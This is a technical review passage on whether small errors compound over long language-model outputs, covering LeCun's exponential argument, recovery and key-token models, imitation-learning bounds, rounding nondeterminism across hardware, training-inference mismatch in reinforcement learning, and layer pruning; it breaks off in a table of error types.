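With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the failure probability rises from 0.1% at the first step to 0.7% at step 200. It passes 100% near step 695, so the approximation must break down well before then. The paper presents the approximation as a qualitative sketch and doesn't estimate c from data. The recurrence also makes the pessimistic assumption that an error keeps its full effect forever.

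The tendency of one error to cause more can't reduce the number of flawless answers, because it only takes effect after a first error. It can only make flawed answers worse or recovery harder. This matters for interpreting *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines repetitive tasks with one correct output. If errors at different positions were independent, the logarithm of the probability of a perfect output would fall linearly with length. The paper describes a faster fall and models it with links between positions, borrowed from the physics of magnets. These links run in both directions, as the paper acknowledges, whereas a language model only writes forwards. Earlier errors can't explain the faster fall, because a perfect output contains none, so the risk of error must rise with position even when all the text so far is correct.

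### What if the model can recover?

The simplest model of recovery has two states, on track and off track. At each token, a model that is on track goes off with probability e, and a model that is off track returns with probability r. If a_t is the probability of being on track after t tokens, then

a_(t+1) = (1 − e)a_t + r(1 − a_t)

The probability stops changing when the flow out of the on-track state equals the flow back, so e × a = r(1 − a), which gives a = r/(e + r). For a model that starts on track, the full solution is

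a_t = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)](1 − e − r)^t

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the model has a 94% chance of being on track after 10 tokens and a 92% chance after 20. The probability then levels off at 91%, however long the answer gets. This long-run figure depends heavily on r. It falls to 50% if r is 0.01 and to 9% if r is 0.001. If r is zero, the probability decays exponentially toward zero, as in LeCun's argument.

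Miranda proposes this two-state chain as an alternative to LeCun's formula and suggests fitting both to success rates at different output lengths. The test would use a strict checker, such as the one for the proof language Lean, to verify the models' work. Miranda reports no results yet.

Recovery doesn't help with every task. In the example above, only 13% of the 200-token answers stay on track throughout, even with recovery. If the test checks only the final answer of a chain of thought, the other 87% may still succeed, because a model can correct a wrong line before it reaches the end. If every line counts, as in a program where a wrong line stays in the file, writing correct lines later doesn't help unless the model also fixes the wrong one.

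The writer Gwern argued in the same forum discussion, before reasoning models became common, that a model writing out an "inner monologue" can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. In that case the probability of error rises and then falls, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise. This is a good objection if e is the rate of ordinary mistakes. But a defender can reply that a mistake the model later fixes never left the tree of correct answers, since the finished answer is right. If e therefore covers only fatal mistakes, the formula still holds, but nobody can estimate e just by counting wrong tokens, and a model could lower it by getting better at noticing its mistakes.

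A recent theory on LeCun's side assumes that models do not recover from errors. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls an output acceptable if it lies within some distance of a reference answer. If every step has at least a probability ε of producing a token that by itself puts the output outside that distance, then the probability that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most exp(−εL), and earlier drift can lower it further. The proof requires that later tokens never bring the output closer to the reference, so it cannot show that models fail to correct themselves. The distance can be defined so that paraphrasing does not increase it.

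Majumdar also argues that errors do less damage in code, where most dependencies between tokens are local, than in poetry, where one early word can affect the whole poem. The theorem supports this less strongly than the description suggests, because it shows only that the extra loss from drift in code is at most exponential, and the paper notes that this limit holds for every task. A more useful result is that drift shrinks if a checker can find and repair deviations along the way. Such a checker is much easier to build for code than for poetry.

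### What if only a few tokens matter?

Since most tokens are easy to predict, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split an answer into k key tokens with a high error rate and n − k others with a low one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

When errors are independent, concentrating the same total risk in fewer tokens always lowers the probability of a correct answer. If 200 tokens each have an error rate of 1%, that probability is 0.99^200, or 13%. If all the risk is instead concentrated in 18 of those tokens, each of the 18 has an error rate of 11.1%, and the probability falls slightly to 0.889^18, or 12%.

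Accuracy could fall more slowly with length if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Suppose a 100-token answer has ten key tokens, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the other tokens are never wrong. About 60% of these answers are right. The table shows what happens when the answer grows to 10,000 tokens.

| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 10,000 | Answers that are right |
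|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | practically none |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 0.6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 20 | 36% |
| Not at all | 10 | 60% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favour the slower kinds of growth because they think even a long argument contains a limited number of critical decisions. That is plausible for some tasks, but they call it a hypothesis. They also say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that their decay curves are based on arguments from other evidence, not fitted to data.

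Their most direct evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. A model's perplexity on these tokens (a measure of how badly it predicts them) had a correlation of about −0.96 with its scores on long-context tasks, while how well it predicted the other tokens was almost unrelated to those scores. This supports the idea that some tokens matter more than others. But a token that depends on distant context isn't necessarily one that can ruin an answer. And if the share stays at 9% as texts get longer, k grows in proportion to length, which is the worst case in the table.

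Arbuzov and colleagues also cite the success of majority voting, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. In one experiment, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points. They argue that if errors compounded uniformly, the repeated attempts would only have produced several failures. That doesn't follow, because if a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, the most common answer will usually be right, even if every token carries the same independent risk of error.

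The error rate on non-key tokens, e_non, also has to keep falling as outputs get longer. If it stays at 0.0001, errors on these tokens alone halve the success rate about every 6,900 tokens, however few key tokens there are. The two-rate formula therefore explains well how LeCun's curve could be wrong, but it has not yet been shown that real answers follow the gentler curve.

### Is the problem in the writing or in the training?

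Razied defends LeCun by attributing the problem to training. A model trained only on human text sees few examples of the kinds of mistakes it makes, and even fewer of how to continue after them. For example, it may write in a chess commentary that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Human chess books rarely contain this mistake, so the model continues as if the statement were true, and its moves stop making sense. Razied accepts that a model could stay coherent if its training data contained enough mistakes with corrections, but expects the necessary dataset to be impossibly large. The original poster doubts this, because a model that corrects small deviations early avoids most of the larger ones.

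Razied's argument is therefore about learning by pure imitation, and it would be much weaker for a model that also learned from its own attempts. It gives no reason to think that writing one token at a time is enough on its own to make long outputs fail.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan treat exponential error accumulation as a problem of inference, where the model reads its own output. They argue that teacher forcing can cause a more worrying failure during training. Because the model always sees the correct earlier tokens of an answer, it can use them to predict the later ones without learning how to solve the problem. It then fails when it has to write the answer without being given those correct tokens. They built a small planning task, easy to learn in principle, on which two different network designs failed in this way, even on problems of the same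 kind as those in training.

Such a failure does not require errors to accumulate. The model may have a tiny average error rate on reference text and still be unable to take the one step that everything else depends on. LeCun's formula predicts a gradual decline with length, but this model would fail as soon as it reached that step.

### What imitation-learning theory proves

Imitation learning studies how a program can learn to act by copying an expert. A language model fits this description if we treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the source of the training text as the expert. The central theoretical question is how the learner's loss grows with the number of steps, H.

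Ross and Bagnell gave the classic worst case in 2010, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) restate it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Suppose a learner errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits. After its first mistake, it enters a state the expert never showed it, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs about H − t steps. Adding up ε(H − t) over all the steps gives roughly

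loss ≈ εH²/2

With ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the learner loses about 48 steps on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, it would lose 0.1. The quadratic formula is an approximation for small εH, since the learner can't lose more than H steps. It is compatible with LeCun's exponential, which gives the probability that no mistake has happened yet, while the quadratic formula estimates the average number of steps lost after a mistake.

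Some examples with only three states reach Ross and Bagnell's quadratic worst case. But that worst case assumes nothing about the learner's training except its average error rate. DAgger, a method in which the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear in tasks where a mistake is easy to recover from.

Foster and colleagues show that ordinary imitation can do better too, if it trains with the logarithmic loss that language models use. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

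loss ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / m

Here m is the number of demonstrations, M is the number of candidate models, and R is the largest possible total reward. The length H does not appear.

The proof relies on the fact that the learner and the expert follow exactly the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether one follows the expert or the learner, so moving from the expert's path to the learner's doesn't amplify the error. The loss after the first disagreement is at most R.

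This result is consistent with LeCun's formula. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, and the theorem bounds the chance of any error in the whole sequence, so the error rate per step must fall roughly as 1/H. If e = 0.1/H, then (1 − e)^H is about 90% at any length. The theorem shows that training on long sequences can reduce e fast enough to offset the effect of length, but not that a model with a fixed e can keep writing indefinitely without error.

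The guarantee has several conditions:

- The set of candidate models has to contain the expert.
- The model has to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, there is more to learn as H grows.
- The total reward must not grow with length. If every step earns its own reward, R equals H and the bound on the loss grows linearly.

The expert also has to be deterministic, which human writers are not. For an expert that acts partly at random, the guaranteed loss falls only with the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations. If every step also earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H² in the worst case. Foster and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer tasks did not increase the learner's loss relative to the expert when reward was normalized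 for length. Performance was also largely independent of length in a simplified language-generation experiment, though those results were less clear-cut.

### When no available model fits the data

The first condition is the hardest to defend for language, because no model of limited size is likely to represent the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when this condition fails in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

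The squared Hellinger distance measures the difference between two distributions P and Q by adding up (√P − √Q)² over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no texts in common. If the best available model is at a distance of ε² from the true distribution, training on next tokens may select a model at a distance of order ε²H, where H is the length of the text in tokens, even with unlimited training data. With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the selected model could be at a distance of order 0.1.

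In principle, this amplification is avoidable. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that another training method keeps the factor constant at any length, but it has to compare candidate models over entire sequences, which is impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm can get close to a constant factor for a simplified class of language models. With a vocabulary of two tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from H to about H/K for any fixed K.

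They also prove that every method based on separate token-by-token losses can amplify error by a factor of order H. The theorem is less general than it sounds, because its example uses separate parameters for each step, unlike a transformer, and the best available model in it differs from the data by only 2^(−H), which is tiny for a long text. The theorem establishes that a barrier exists, but we can infer little from it about how much errors will compound in an actual language model.

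### Adding up the error over a sequence

The answer changes if one measures the error by KL divergence. Let P be the distribution of whole texts from the original source and Q the distribution from the model. Each text's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio P/Q is a sum:

log P(text)/Q(text) = Σ log p_t(token t)/q_t(token t)

Here p_t and q_t are the next-token probabilities given the text before position t. Averaging both sides over texts from P gives the chain rule:

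KL(P‖Q) = Σ E_P[KL(p_t‖q_t)]

The KL divergence of the whole sequence is exactly the sum of the average divergences at each token, with no additional term for compounding. If the average is 0.001 nats per token, a text of 10,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. The per-token averages use text from the original source, so researchers can measure them with teacher forcing. Their sum still measures how far the distribution of texts the model would produce by sampling on its own is from the source's distribution.

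*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses this rule to show that the growth Rohatgi and colleagues found depends on the choice of distance. The paper assumes a limit on how far any candidate model can underestimate a token's probability. The table compares the results for models that share parameters across steps.

| Distance | How much training multiplies the best model's misfit | Extra error from limited data |
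|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | By a factor of order H | No growth with H |
| KL divergence | By a constant factor | Grows in proportion to H |

Using KL divergence removes the amplification of the misfit but adds a term that grows with length to the error from limited data. Xu and colleagues consider this an improvement because more data can reduce that term. The total error can still grow with length despite their constant factor, because the best available model usually fits a long text worse than a short one. If that model's divergence is 0.001 nats per token, it reaches 10 nats at 10,000 tokens, and the constant factor multiplies those 10 nats.

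### Ten nats of difference

A divergence of 10 nats means that a text from the original source is, on geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under the source as under the model. This does not necessarily mean that the model's long texts are bad, although one commenter in the forum discussion argues along those lines that text from a model becomes exponentially less probable, compared with typical human text, as it gets longer.

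The argument fails even before we consider the quality of the text. Suppose human writers use a common word 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, while the model always uses the common word. The model's text is more probable under the human distribution than typical human text. It is still unusual because it never contains the rare word, but, as the post's author replies, unusual text can be perfectly coherent.

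Rohatgi and colleagues relate these distances to quality by considering every possible way to score a text from 0 to 1. The largest loss in average score under any of them equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. Xu and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound this loss by √(KL/2). If KL grows by 0.001 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens can lose at most 0.22 points on any such score. Beyond 2,000 tokens, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the loss.

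A bound too weak to rule out any amount of harm is not evidence that harm occurs. Suppose a text contains 10,000 free choices between "big" and "large". The original model writes "big" 50% of the time, and a compressed copy does so 52.2% of the time. Each choice contributes 0.001 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 10 nats. The original writes "big" about 5,000 times and the copy about 5,220 times, with a typical random variation of 50, so counting the words would distinguish the two about 99 times in 100. If texts were scored on whether they used "big" fewer than 5,110 times, the copy would score far worse, but no reader would notice a difference in quality.

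The same 10 nats could come from a single token. If the original always writes the one digit that makes an answer correct, and the copy gives this digit a probability of 0.0045%, the divergence at that position is 10 nats. Even if the copy matches the original everywhere else, nearly all its answers are wrong.

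## What can a rounding difference do to a long answer?

Rounding differences give the cleanest test of how small errors affect long answers, because the weights, the prompt and the decoding method stay the same and only the precision or order of the arithmetic changes. Pruning and quantization change the model itself, so a worse answer may reflect a lost ability. Rounding differences are enough to change the text of most long answers and to move the score on a small test by many points, but there is little sign that they lower accuracy on average.

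### Why the order of additions matters

Most language models run in BF16 (bfloat16), which keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1. The next number after 1 in BF16 is therefore about 1.0078, and anything in between is rounded to one of the two. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, keeps 10 digits after the leading 1, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23.

Yuan and colleagues give an example with the numbers a = 0.0027, b = 0.0016 and c = 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. The result in BF16 depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

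- (a + b) + c: the small numbers add up to 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078.
- a + (b + c): the first sum is 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The same two orders differ by about 0.001 in FP16 and not at all in FP32.

A language model adds up thousands of products for every number it computes. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. Users of a hosted model usually control none of these.

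### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan and colleagues ran four models, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding under twelve settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of the results across the twelve settings, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition maths problems from 2024, and MATH500 is a set of 500.

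| | AIME'24 accuracy in BF16 (points) | In FP16 | In FP32 | MATH500 accuracy in BF16 (points) | AIME'24 length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 119 |

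Each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.33 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to 2.7 problems. The score would vary by about the same amount if a fair coin toss decided each answer.

It's unlikely that all 30 problems had an even chance of being answered correctly. Twelve scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, and if they behave like independent draws, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 6.5 to 15.5 points. Fifteen problems with even odds would be enough to produce a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The same uncertainty may explain why one model appears less stable in FP16 than in BF16.

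On MATH500, each problem is worth 0.2 points, so the first model's standard deviation of 1.04 points equals about five problems. Yet at least two of the twelve settings produced different text on more than 90% of the problems, so different text often led to the same result. More than five answers may still have switched between right and wrong, because switches in opposite directions cancel in the score. In FP32, the text differed on only 2.2% of the problems.

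Yuan and colleagues computed the standard deviation of output length separately for each problem, and the table shows the averages. A standard deviation of 9,190 tokens would result if, for example, six runs took 8,000 tokens and the other six took about 25,600. Researchers trying to make models reason more briefly could therefore mistake the effect of a hardware change for a reduction of thousands of tokens due to their method.

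The models without long reasoning varied much less on AIME'24, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Yuan and colleagues let them write at most 2,048 tokens, against 32,768 for the reasoning models. With that limit, the standard deviation of their answer lengths could not have exceeded about 1,070 tokens. On MATH500, the two kinds of model also differed much less in how much their accuracy varied.

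### More tokens, more chances to flip

Reasoning models might diverge more because rounding changes their token probabilities more at each step, because their top candidate tokens are nearly tied more often, or because their outputs are longer. The first explanation looks unlikely. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran three general models and one reasoning model repeatedly on several types of GPU while varying the other requests in the batch. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where the first run diverged, so the preceding text was the same in every run. The probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four models.

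Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied a lot, while those near 0 or 1 varied little. The softmax function would produce this pattern even if rounding disturbed every logit equally, because the same change in a logit moves a probability of 0.5 much more than one of 0.99. Fu and colleagues conclude that differences between models probably come from how many uncertain tokens they produce and how long their answers are.

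Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens in reasoning models often had nearly equal probabilities, like "know" and "have" in the earlier example. In such cases, rounding determines which one the model picks.

As an output gets longer, two runs can become almost certain to diverge even if the numerical error never grows. The arithmetic is the same as in LeCun's formula, with "identical" in place of "correct". If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, only about one pair of runs in 22,000 is still identical at 10,000 tokens. FP16 has steps one-eighth the size of those in BF16. If flips become rarer in proportion, about 29% of pairs would still be identical at that length.

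FP32 prevents nearly all of these flips, but it needs about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use, so all calculations run in FP32. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged on MATH500. It makes runs more consistent, but doesn't necessarily make the answers better.

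### Hidden until a token flips

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a tiny random vector to the numbers representing the prompt in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the disturbed copies with greedy decoding and compared their hidden states at every token to see what happens to a disturbance before it changes a word.

In about 90% of the pairs, the copies wrote the same text at first. The difference between their hidden states stayed small during this period and sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the hidden states diverged within a few steps.

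The runs probably stay together until they reach a near-tie that even a small error can tip. Jaca and colleagues instead describe the flip as the moment when an accumulated perturbation crosses a threshold, but the difference between runs can shrink before the flip, which doesn't look like steady accumulation. In Du and colleagues' comparison of two 16-bit formats, the numerical error was also slightly smaller where the outputs split than elsewhere.

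The network did not greatly amplify the disturbance within a single pass either. The disturbance grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its original size, except where it was too small for the number format to represent.

To find out how the disturbance travels forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost immediately. With a medium window, they didn't diverge during the runs, because the model wrote enough identical tokens to push the disturbed prompt out of the window. With longer windows, the prompt stayed inside the window and the texts eventually diverged. The disturbance therefore travelled through the stored context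 even while the texts were still identical.

Jaca and colleagues disturbed the prompt only once, whereas ordinary rounding adds new errors at every step. A medium window that eventually excludes that disturbance would not remove the new errors.

### Is it chaos?

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

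d_t ≈ d₀ exp(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive λ means that the copies separate. If λ is 0.1 per token, a difference of one millionth reaches a size of 1 after about 138 tokens.

Ordinary text generation is sensitive to small changes, like a chaotic system, but the differences don't grow this smoothly. Jaca and colleagues found that they grew in jumps, which exponential curves usually fitted poorly. They therefore also measured how many tokens pass before the first flip. They conclude that the discrete choice of tokens prevents a robust overall estimate of λ. With greedy decoding, a small enough disturbance doesn't change the text unless two tokens are exactly tied.

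A text generator's state is its entire context, which grows with every token and so never repeats. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, names this as a limit of the analogy. According to Farid, researchers have measured the divergence of nearby generations, but nobody has yet measured the Lyapunov exponent of generation itself. Farid lists this as an open problem because the exponent would show how fast early errors grow when a model reads its own output.

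Chaos in the strict sense does occur in a related system, where the model's next input is the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the vector of one chosen token. Small differences are then no longer erased by the choice of a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied such a loop. Each step used only a fixed prompt and the latest average as input, so the state did not grow. Depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network, the loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic.

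Using 64-bit arithmetic, Jones then changed only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches. This eventually changed the most probable tokens in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic loops diverged at about the step expected from their exponents. At a typical exponent of 0.3 per step, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach 1% after about 107 steps. But in BF16, both kinds of loop usually diverged within a few steps.

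Jones stresses that this loop is a different system from ordinary generation, so its exponents don't apply there. The experiments still help separate the effect of feedback from the rounding error at each step. When a small model fed averages back in this way, changing the batch altered 47% of its answers to a set of short addition problems. Resetting the stored numbers to those of a reference run before each feedback step, so that rounding differences could not carry over, reduced this to 0.8%.

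A test on GSM8K supports the same conclusion. Jones ran a 7-billion-parameter model with Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds averages back into the model as it reasons. Changing the batch size altered 21% of the answers. Only 6% changed when both runs received the same recorded averages, which is a form of teacher forcing.

With ordinary greedy reasoning, only 2.3% of the same model's answers changed. Choosing discrete tokens can't fully explain this stability, because 17.6% of answers still changed when Soft Thinking fed back only the most probable token. The Soft Thinking setup answered 22% to 30% of problems correctly, compared with 89% for ordinary reasoning, so the difference in stability may partly reflect how uncertain the model was.

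### Does average accuracy fall?

When rounding decides a near-tie between two continuations, there is no obvious reason to expect worse answers on average. If the model gives both the same probability, rounding should replace a better continuation with a worse one about as often as the reverse. Sampling also picks between such continuations, by design.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They ran a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model in three number formats, with answers limited to about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, and sampled 32 answers to each problem. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on AIME'24 and on AMC'23, an easier maths competition.

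| | AMC'23, 8K limit | AIME'24, 8K limit | AMC'23, 32K limit | AIME'24, 32K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 50.4 | 22.6 | 62.4 | 29.9 |
| FP16 | 50.6 | 20.1 | 63.1 | 30.9 |
| FP32 | 51.5 | 22.3 | 62.4 | 28.4 |

No format consistently scores highest. BF16 beats FP32 by 1.5 points on the longer AIME test, where harm from accumulated rounding errors should have been easiest to see. Each AIME score is based on 960 sampled answers, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points, and differences of this size are not surprising.

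Yuan and colleagues' sampling results also suggest that accuracy varies around a stable average. They compared the average scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 across six hardware settings. With 16 answers per problem, the standard deviation was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers, it fell to 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so FP32 was no more stable than BF16. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average of several sampled runs, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

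Jones looked for a link between chaos and wrong answers on 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers. A model's ordinary sampled answers were 7.1 points less accurate on prompts where its continuous loop was chaotic. The gap disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty. Accuracy was then 0.15 points higher on the chaotic prompts, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

A length limit can turn a harmless difference into a wrong answer. If one run takes a longer route, it may reach the limit before it gives an answer. Jones compared two batch sizes in three reasoning models, with limits of 1,536 steps for thinking and 256 tokens for the answer. With ordinary sampled reasoning, 132 answers changed, all on problems where at least one run had reached a limit. None of the 477 answers that finished within both limits changed, but those problems were probably also easier, so the limits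 may not explain the whole difference. In a further test with a larger thinking limit, 17.2% of one model's sampled answers still changed.

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights and tests with short final answers. The evidence also applies only to rounding at 16 bits or more. Low-bit quantization disturbs the model much more and can lower its average accuracy.

### When rounding affects training

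Rounding can do lasting damage in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For speed, an inference engine generates the answers, and a separate training engine recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights. The two engines use the same weights but round differently, so the model is in effect trained on text from a slightly different model.

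Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two engines gave to whole answers. The mismatch grew with answer length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. They attribute the growth to errors that accumulate during autoregressive generation.

But the mismatch would grow with length even if the engines differed by the same amount at every token, because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If the engines' log probabilities typically differ by 0.01 per token, in random directions, the total difference after 10,000 tokens is typically about 1, so their probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 2.7. Both engines score the same text, so changed tokens can't cause the growth. The measurement therefore doesn't show that later tokens are more error-prone than earlier ones.

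The mismatch destabilised training. Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 maths problems that their model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, training with GRPO, a standard method, peaked at 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. In FP16, training reached about 99%. Training in BF16 also became stable when the inference engine used FP32, but generating the answers then took almost three times as long.

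Here the error causes degradation, unlike the flips in a single answer, because it feeds back through the weights as well as the text. It biases each weight update, and the updated model then writes the answers for the next round.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that precision is the root cause. When they trained a model with 4 billion weights, the mismatch rose and accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. They then suppressed the mismatch by cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of its value. If the mismatch were a fixed amount of rounding noise, changing the learning rate should not have affected it. They also report that switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in their own experiment.

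Zhang and colleagues suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the network amplifies rounding errors, but they have not confirmed this. Qi and colleagues' results are compatible with the idea, because the mismatch in their failing runs also grew before the collapse. The two explanations can both be partly right, because rounding causes this kind of mismatch and the state of the weights affects how much damage a given rounding error does.

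Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the training signal is at most C × T², where T is the length of the answer and C depends on the mismatch per token. The square arises for much the same reason as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, since early differences affect the text that later steps continue from. In their runs, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to at least 3,000, which raises this limit at least ninefold, though the actual error may be far below it. They treat the jump in length, which came around step 100, as a warning sign, and halve the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the step number of the jump. The first cut came at step 204 for one model and step 160 for another, and training stayed stable in both tests.

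Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of mismatch, a small router that sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the logits of the two engines on identical text. In a model without a router, the differences were small and consistent with BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large.

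Yu and colleagues trace many of the large differences to the router. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and the difference then passes through all the later layers. A tiny error can thus become a large one even when the text stays the same. One remedy, called routing replay, makes both engines use the same experts.

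## When a pruned model fails to write, is compounding to blame?

Pruned models often keep their multiple-choice scores but fail when they have to write. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Compounding: the model could still answer, but small errors build up as it reads its own output.
- Lost ability: pruning removed a skill, such as arithmetic, that the written tests need more than the multiple-choice tests do.
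- Help from the options: a multiple-choice test shows the model the right answer, or lets it guess.

Harder subjects in written tests don't fully explain the gap. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two models with 8 billion weights and tested them on MMLU. Only the first few layers mattered much when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle or late layers also caused large drops when the models had to write.

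Asking a pruned model questions that have one-token answers, without giving it answer choices, helps to test whether compounding is to blame. The model never reads its own output on these questions, so it should still do well if compounding is the main problem. It should do badly if it has lost the necessary skill or needs the choices to find the answer.

### One digit, no options

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues ran this test in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed the quarter of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's layers that changed their input least, then gave the model problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. In one version, the model was marked right if it gave the correct digit the highest probability. In the other, it wrote freely and a program extracted the answer. They then retrained the pruned model on text written by the unpruned model and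 repeated both versions.

| | Single digit | Free writing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 96% | 80% | 16 points |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% | 15 points |
| Pruned and retrained | 74% | 59% | 15 points |

Pruning lowered the model's score by 59 points when it wrote only a single digit, where errors could not compound, and by 58 points when it wrote freely. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the lower scores for free writing to compounding, but the unpruned model has the same deficit. Some of that deficit may come from answers that the program failed to extract.

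Compounding looks slightly more important if we compare proportions. The unpruned model wrote the right answer 83% as often as it picked the right digit. At the same ratio, the pruned model would have scored about 31% in free writing, but it scored 22%. By this rough estimate, worse arithmetic accounts for 49 of the 58 points lost, and some extra difficulty with writing accounts for the other nine. After retraining, the same calculation predicts 62%. The actual score was 59%, a difference that chance could explain on 200 problems.

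Other models also got worse at arithmetic. Across three model families, average accuracy on single-digit arithmetic fell from 72.5% to 29%, then recovered to 51.1% after retraining. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed did not recover even after training on nearly 100 billion tokens.

### Sums and brackets in longer answers

In one GSM8K problem, 32 chickens each lay six eggs a day, and the task is to find how many eggs they lay in a week. A pruned model set the problem up correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then carried that error into the next step and made a new one, multiplying 364 by 7 and getting 2,448 instead of 2,548.

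Programs fail in a similar way when a bracket is missing or of the wrong kind. Shrestha and colleagues gave the Qwen model 200 Python expressions that lacked only their final bracket, which could be round, square or curly. The unpruned model supplied the right one 85% of the time, the pruned model 40% and the retrained model 49.5%. A random guess among the three kinds would be right about a third of the time. Compounding can't explain this result either, because the model had written none of the preceding text.

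To find out how often arithmetic errors spoil longer solutions, the researchers had another language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the unpruned Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. The last two columns scale these counts by each model's error rate. The unpruned model solved 89.4% of the problems, and the retrained one solved 29.4%.

| Type of error | Unpruned, per 100 wrong answers | Retrained, per 100 wrong answers | Unpruned, per 1,000 problems | Retrained, per 1,000 problems |
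|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 67 | 66 | 71 | 466 |
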